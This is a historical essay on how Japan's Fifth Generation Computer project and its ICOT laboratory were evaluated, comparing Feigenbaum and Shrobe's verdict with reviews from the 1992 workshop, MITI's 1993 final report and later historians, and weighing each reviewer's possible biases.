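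The panel also found that Hitachi and Fujitsu were supporting expert systems for their customers, so the manufacturers had not become disenchanted with AI as a whole. If they lost interest in ICOT's work, it was probably because they already had a form of AI that sold. This supports Feigenbaum and Shrobe's explanation, although Feigenbaum had spent much of his career promoting expert systems and might be expected to consider them the better investment.

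There is little direct evidence of the manufacturers' mood. Shapiro joked that the evaluation workshop at the 1992 conference, where one speaker after another praised the project and asked for more time, resembled "psychological warfare" against two MITI officials, with side effects on the heads of company laboratories. That suggests the companies still needed persuading, but it does not show when their doubts began. They may not have developed ICOT's prototypes because they saw no market, and the lack of products would then have confirmed their view. In *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*, Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory warned that industrial consortia with government support may be unable to "read the market", particularly over the long term. ICOT had committed itself to logic programming in 1982 and was bound by that choice for a decade.

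### The goals ICOT narrowed or dropped

ICOT had also dropped some of the applications in the 1981 plan, or had never seriously begun them. In 1986 the computer scientist Brian Gaines wrote in *Sixth Generation Computing* that the project had begun with great emphasis on AI and human-computer interaction, but that ICOT's activities involved "no direct research" on either. The laboratory had concentrated on fast Prolog machines and database machines. Gaines relied on a 1984 account of ICOT's work, so his remark describes the first stage of the project and is too harsh for the later ones. By 1992 ICOT had a legal reasoner and several language programs.

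The exhibits at the final conference give a rough idea of where the main application goals ended up:

| Goal in the 1981 plan | Exhibits in 1992 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language and question answering | Laputa, a parallel language processor; Dulcinea, which generated argument texts; a discourse analyser | Narrowed to research prototypes |
| Machine translation | None | Probably dropped |
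| Speech | None | Probably dropped |
| Storage and retrieval of pictures | None | Probably dropped |
| Large knowledge bases | Kappa-P, a database system; Quixote, a language for representing knowledge | Software built, planned size not shown |

A missing exhibit does not prove that ICOT had dropped the work, since ICOT wrote a go program that is not on the list either. But other evidence also suggests that ICOT had dropped it. Bibel mentioned that the project had dropped "some less central topics", for what he considered good reasons. The journal issue with Feigenbaum and Shrobe's paper also contained separate evaluations of ICOT's main lines of research, and dblp's listing of the issue includes nothing on speech, pictures or translation.

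The issue included a six-page assessment, *Evaluation of ICOT's natural language research* (Barnett and Yamada, 1993), so natural language had survived as a field of research at ICOT. But the three programs for analysing and generating text fell far short of the plan, which had also called for machine translation.

The planning committee had blamed the slow progress in language mostly on slow and badly designed computers. ICOT never really tested this idea, because its fast machines were ready only in the last year or two of the project, and by then it had little speech or translation work to run on them. In 1985 a Japanese government advisory council had already taken a different view. According to Gaines's summary of its proposals, the council wanted a new programme that drew on physiology, psychology and linguistics as well as logic, and it thought a breakthrough was necessary before computers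 could cope with the differences between people's voices. Neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text and speech eventually enabled computers to translate and converse. They did not use logic programming, but they needed far more computing power than ICOT had, so the committee was partly right about speed.

The work on knowledge bases is harder to judge. Shojiro Nishio's paper in the same journal issue, subtitled "expectations and achievements", covered ICOT's data and knowledge base system, so this line of work also lasted to the end. Bibel described how Quixote ran on top of Kappa-P, which ran on top of KL1, and he was impressed that the language of the operating system could also be used to store knowledge. The 1981 plan, however, had set targets for size and retrieval time. A database system and a language for writing down knowledge are tools for reaching such targets, but someone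 still has to supply the knowledge. The advisory council noted in 1985 that expert systems contained specific but not general knowledge, and it listed common sense among the things researchers still had to formalise. McCarthy had asked about this gap when he visited ICOT two years earlier.

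## How other reviewers judged the project

Most outside assessments of the project come from a workshop that ICOT held during the Tokyo conference, on the afternoon and evening of 3 June 1992. ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) lists 21 overseas participants, and neither Feigenbaum nor Shrobe is among them. The workshop reports are therefore a useful check on their paper, although the reports' writers had ties of their own.

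### The workshop of June 1992

ICOT's guide describes the guests as leading researchers who had "cooperated and encouraged this ten-year project". ICOT wanted to collect their opinions and to thank them. Kazuhiro Fuchi, the director of ICOT's research centre, chaired the workshop, and two of his managers ran the session where the guests gave their evaluations. The audience included MITI officials, representatives of the manufacturers and members of the working group that was preparing MITI's own evaluation.

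Ten guests spoke for ten minutes each. According to ICOT's *Preface* to the proceedings, the organisers asked guests who had already collaborated on research to give presentations. ICOT had built on earlier work by some of the speakers, including David Warren, Keith Clark and Shapiro. Few people outside this group knew the work well enough to assess it in detail, but general praise from within the group is weak evidence.

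Shapiro called the speakers who lobbied MITI the "Logic Programming Mafia". He had no reason to think they had coordinated their talks, and he suggested that their close agreement might mean their opinions were sensible. But people who share a research field and want it to keep its funding can also agree without coordinating.

If the workshop was partly lobbying, its criticisms deserve more weight than its praise, but some of the criticisms also suited the speakers. Complaints that the project was unfinished, or that its software ran only on ICOT's machines, gave MITI a reason to keep ICOT open. Shapiro reports that some speakers also called the size of the hardware investment a mistake. Nobody gained in the same way from telling MITI this, so it is among the more credible things said that evening. It also fits the workstation speeds in Van Roy's survey.

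The same people also supplied much of the later commentary. *The Fifth Generation Project* (Shapiro, Warren and colleagues, 1993), a collection of personal perspectives, appeared the following March. Eight of its nine contributors are on ICOT's list of workshop participants, four of them as ICOT staff, so the collection is hardly an independent second set of opinions. Among the workshop's reviewers, Michard is a partial exception, having had no direct contact with ICOT's researchers before the conference.

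### Four ways to measure success

The journal issue containing Feigenbaum and Shrobe's paper also had an overview of the project and an editorial by Reind van de Riet, who asked, "success or failure?" Bibel had explained a year earlier why the answer depends on the test. He described four tests and named them after the people who might apply them.

| Test | What it compares | Bibel's result |
|---|---|---|
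| Accountant's | Results with the targets of the 1981 plan | Core targets met, some less central topics dropped |
| Journalist's | Results with public expectations | Left aside, though he noted the poor press in the United States |
| Economist's | Economic impact so far | Total failure, with a possibly enormous impact later |
| Scientist's | The world with the project and the world without it | Outstanding success |

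Bibel preferred the last test and applied it broadly. He credited the project with prompting research programmes in America and Europe, and with making Western scientists treat Japanese colleagues as equals. The scientific result that most impressed him was the use of a single language, KL1, for everything from machine design to applications.

Many computer scientists had thought logic unsuitable for writing operating systems, because a true logical statement stays true, while an operating system has to keep track of things that change, such as which programs are running. Bibel concluded from PIMOS, ICOT's operating system of about 133,000 lines of code, that this objection was wrong. He was less sure that ICOT had needed special hardware. He expected specialised machines to win eventually but admitted that nobody could yet answer the question satisfactorily.

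However, Bibel's test only compares the project with no project at all, when MITI could have spent the money on other research or on running KL1 on commercial computers. Some of the benefits he lists, such as international contacts, might have come from any large and open programme. He also wrote that logic had improved software production "by orders of magnitude", but supporting that claim would require a comparison with teams writing the same programs in another language. He conceded that readers might consider him biased, and asked what was wrong with sharing a vision in science.

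Philip Treleaven of University College London used an even broader test. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (1992), he called the project a major success, mainly because of its effect on software research in Japan and on how governments organise joint research. He thought the plan was the most valuable part because it had brought experts together, gathered information from around the world and given Japanese industry a shared view of the future. He conceded that some estimates for speech processing had been too ambitious.

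Treleaven also remarked that replacing "logic" with "neural networks" in the old plan would give almost exactly the plan for Japan's next programme, Real World Computing. He meant this as praise for the old plan, but it could equally mean that the planners would have written much the same document whichever technology they chose. In that case, the plan's quality is little evidence of whether logic programming was a good choice. By Treleaven's standard, the project could have succeeded even if none of the machines had worked well.

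### Unfinished research and trained researchers

Seif Haridi and Siwert Sundstrom of the Swedish Institute of Computer Science combined praise with more specific technical criticism in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*. They wrote that the internal technical results surpassed expectations, given the fixed schedule and temporary staff, but that the project was unfinished. They acknowledged that ICOT had influenced the founding of their institute.

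Haridi and Sundstrom thought that the project's scientific and industrial aims were largely incompatible. Research benefits from keeping experienced people, but their companies benefit when they return with their knowledge. A fixed deadline also hinders research, because researchers who must deliver a prototype spend the last years building it. They believed that ICOT had advanced the field in its first two stages and then spent most of the last four years developing what it had already envisioned.

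One of their criticisms concerns ICOT's change of programming language. Much of the early research on natural language used ESP, which combined Prolog with object-oriented programming. ICOT then moved to KL1 and tried to translate Prolog's style of programming into it. This only partly worked, so ICOT could not make full use of its earlier results. If ICOT's researchers had this much difficulty moving programs to KL1, customers with software in ordinary programming languages would have had more trouble.

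They also doubted that the hardware suited KL1. The machines lacked a global address space, a single numbering of all memory that lets any processor refer to data anywhere in the machine. Without it, dividing work among processors is harder because someone has to manage where the data are stored. They criticised ICOT for not responding when the field moved from dedicated to general-purpose hardware after 1985.

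But they saw a benefit to the manufacturers in building some of the same machines. When processors keep copies of data in their own fast memories, called caches, the hardware must prevent one processor from using a copy that another has made obsolete. The engineers who built PIM/p, PIM/c and PIM/k learned how to do this. Successful commercial parallel computers were starting to work the same way, so a manufacturer could use that knowledge even if it never sold an inference machine.

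Tick considered the training of researchers one of the project's main results. ICOT gave engineers from rival companies a place to work together and electronic mail to reach colleagues abroad, both unusual in Japanese companies in the early 1980s. Many earned doctorates from their work there, and several became professors. Some changed employers in a country where people expected to stay with one company for life, and Tick thought these moves had surprised some of the companies.

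Tick had seen this from the inside, but he called his own views "unsubstantiated" and gave no numbers. The New York Times reported that the project had trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science. The lower figure is plausible for ICOT itself, since a laboratory of about 100 people on three- or four-year assignments would train roughly 300 in eleven years. The higher figure would have to include engineers who worked on the project at their own companies.

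Japan may not have needed to build parallel inference machines to provide the training, even if it was as valuable as Tick believed. Tick asked whether each generation would require a national project of this size to create such networks. He proposed a permanent computer science institute instead, which could train people without having to deliver advanced products by a deadline.

### MITI's own evaluation

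MITI's committee for basic computer technology finished its evaluation on 30 March 1993. The committee's report, *第五世代コンピュータ・プロジェクト 最終評価報告書* ("Fifth Generation Computer Project: Final Evaluation Report", 1993), is very favourable. It reports speeds of 156 million LIPS for PIM/p and 153 million for PIM/m, so Feigenbaum and Shrobe's figure of 150 million fits both machines. PIM/m had exceeded the peak its designers published, while PIM/p reached only about three fifths of the speed ICOT had expected.

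The committee took 100 million LIPS as the original target and concluded that ICOT had greatly exceeded it, without mentioning the upper end of the 1981 range. It was even more lenient about the knowledge base machine. The 1981 plan set a storage target, but the committee considered the goal met because the PIM had a file system. It also reported that speed rose almost in proportion to the number of processors up to about a thousand, although the largest machine had 512 processors.

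A program that simulated electronic circuits ran 166 times as fast on 256 processors as on one. ICOT wrote it in only about three person-months, which the committee put at less than a tenth of the usual effort for parallel software. The committee was relying on general experience, not on a second team writing the same simulator, so the exact ratio means little. But three person-months is short for a parallel program that used a complicated algorithm, and this supports the praise of KL1 as a practical tool.

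The committee also openly acknowledged that ICOT had given up its speech and picture goals. It explained that a computer had turned out to need an enormous store of organised background knowledge to treat speech and pictures as more than numerical data. ICOT therefore concentrated on natural language and knowledge representation from the middle stage on, and it never built a working interface system. With this explanation, the committee came close to conceding McCarthy's 1983 objection.

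MITI's committee and Feigenbaum and Shrobe largely agreed on the facts about the applications. The committee acknowledged that many problems remained before anyone could build full practical systems, but it maintained that ICOT had written the applications to test its technology, so a program could have served its purpose without ever leaving the laboratory. Feigenbaum and Shrobe instead asked whether customers found the programs effective, a test that a program confined to the laboratory failed.

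The committee was probably not fully independent of ICOT. The workshop guide names Hidehiko Tanaka of the University of Tokyo as the committee's chair, and Tick writes that a Professor Tanaka there had worked closely with ICOT on inference machines for ten years. The guide also lists Atsuhiro Goto of the telephone company NTT in the evaluation working group, and Tick had worked with an A. Goto on caches for such machines while at ICOT. If these are the same people, as seems likely, some of MITI's evaluators were assessing research they had taken part in.

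MITI's committee concluded that the project had set an example for future national projects in Japan. In *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research* (1997), the economists Odagiri, Nakamura and Shibuya doubted that it could be a model for later projects, though they saw benefits in it. They considered the spread of new knowledge beyond the project the most important of these. They also found that a temporary institute with staff on loan was an effective answer to the low mobility of Japanese researchers, which gives Tick's argument some independent support.

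The spread of knowledge they emphasized may also help explain why the manufacturers lost interest. Knowledge that everyone can use is a good return on public money, but it gives each company less reason to develop a product that its competitors could copy.

### The authors' own interests

Feigenbaum and Shrobe had interests that could have affected their verdict, though not all in the same direction. Feigenbaum had forecast in 1983 that the project would largely succeed, so a favourable assessment would have made him look right. He had also co-founded two expert-system companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp (IEEE Computer Society, *Edward A. Feigenbaum*, 1995). In *Edward Feigenbaum's Personal Comments on the Collection*, he described a 1986 conflict-of-interest form that named both companies and Sequent, a maker of commercial parallel computers, which he advised and in which he held early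 stock. The form does not show what he still owned in 1993.

Shrobe was affiliated with Symbolics, which made computers for Lisp, the language most American AI researchers used instead of Prolog. Symbolics stood to gain if buyers decided Prolog had no future. But the abstract's warmest praise is for ICOT's parallel logic programming system, which is hard to explain as bias towards Lisp. Symbolics's special-purpose AI computers had also competed with ordinary workstations, so Shrobe had some reason to sympathise with ICOT's hardware designers.

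Feigenbaum knew from his own business that customers avoid languages outside the mainstream. In the Computer History Museum's *AI: Expert Systems Pioneer Meeting* (2018), he recalled trying to sell IntelliCorp's software to the department that ran the main computers at Shell, the oil company. The manager thought he was crazy to want Lisp on them. His story suggests that the problem was not specific to Prolog.

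Other reviewers support most of the paper's main findings. MITI's committee reported about the same speed, and nearly everyone at the workshop praised KL1. The support for the finding about applications is particularly strong because it comes from people who wanted ICOT to do well. Shapiro had hoped that by the end of the ten years logic programming would be superior beyond doubt and commercial applications would be well under way. He concluded that ICOT's programs had shown the approach to be practical but not conclusively better. Keith Clark believed ICOT's claims for KL1 but told the laboratory that people outside Japan still considered them unproven.

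Hervé Gallaire came closest to Feigenbaum and Shrobe's verdict, a year before they published it. He had directed ECRC, a research laboratory shared by the European computer makers Bull, ICL and Siemens, and he admitted that its similarity to ICOT might bias his judgement. In *Report on FGCS Project*, he wrote that he had expected to see "actual use" of the technology by the end of the project. He was disappointed to see few real-world applications and no direct effect on computer manufacturers. He suggested that ICOT try an ordinary application such as a payroll package, which rules could make easier to adapt to each customer.

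The claim that the manufacturers were disenchanted has less support. Gallaire noticed that they were not using the results but did not describe their mood. Haridi and Sundstrom wrote that ICOT would have to move its software to commercial machines before the companies adopted it more eagerly, which at least implies that they had been slow to adopt it.

The part of the explanation that blames Prolog has the weakest support. According to Shapiro, the workshop's speakers all seemed to agree that ICOT had reduced its impact by offering the software only on its own machines, which is a complaint about hardware and distribution. Stickel's wish to combine KL1 with other languages is closer to Feigenbaum and Shrobe's point, but he wanted to extend KL1 and did not consider logic programming a mistake. Feigenbaum and Shrobe's commercial interests matter most for the claim about Prolog, so it deserves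 the most caution.

### Later recollections and histories

Feigenbaum later said more about how Americans had used his warning than about the Japanese machines. In comments on the papers he gave Stanford in 2005, he recalled that his part in the national debate over investment in computer science began with the 1983 book. The book also led to contacts with members of Congress, and in 1989 he was still discussing research funding with Congressman Tom Campbell.

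At the 2018 meeting, the historian Colin Garvey asked whether the fading of the Japanese threat had hurt expert systems. Feigenbaum denied that their funding had dried up because Japan no longer seemed dangerous. He said that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, had used the Fifth Generation project as an "excuse" to get money for an AI programme it had supported since the 1960s.

This recollection came 35 years later, from someone whose research DARPA had funded. If it is accurate, the American spending of the 1980s is poor evidence that officials believed the warning, because they wanted the money anyway. Feigenbaum also said that expert-system companies had sold mainly to research groups and met "a giant wall" when they approached the departments that ran a company's everyday computing. Maintaining one famous system at the computer maker DEC cost $2.7 million a year because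 the products it dealt with kept changing. Expert systems had reached customers, as the JTEC panel found in Japan, but their makers, like ICOT, had difficulty getting their work into everyday use.

Historians have since asked whether commercial success was a fair test. *Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Fifth Generation* (Garvey, 2019) argued that the project was open, international and aimed at public goods, and that it had not planned any commercial technologies. According to Garvey, American experts nevertheless portrayed it as an economic threat, other governments responded with their own AI programmes, and people later remembered it as a failure. *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race* (Garvey, 2020) treated this reaction as the start of a worldwide race that lasted more than a decade.

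Other scholars describe the project's purpose differently. In *The Next Generation Computer*, Evan Donahue of the University of Tokyo calls it an effort by MITI to overtake the American computer industry. The 1981 plan partly supports both views, because it set no sales targets but included hopes for bargaining power and wide use. The manufacturers lent ICOT their engineers for a decade and presumably hoped for something they could eventually sell.
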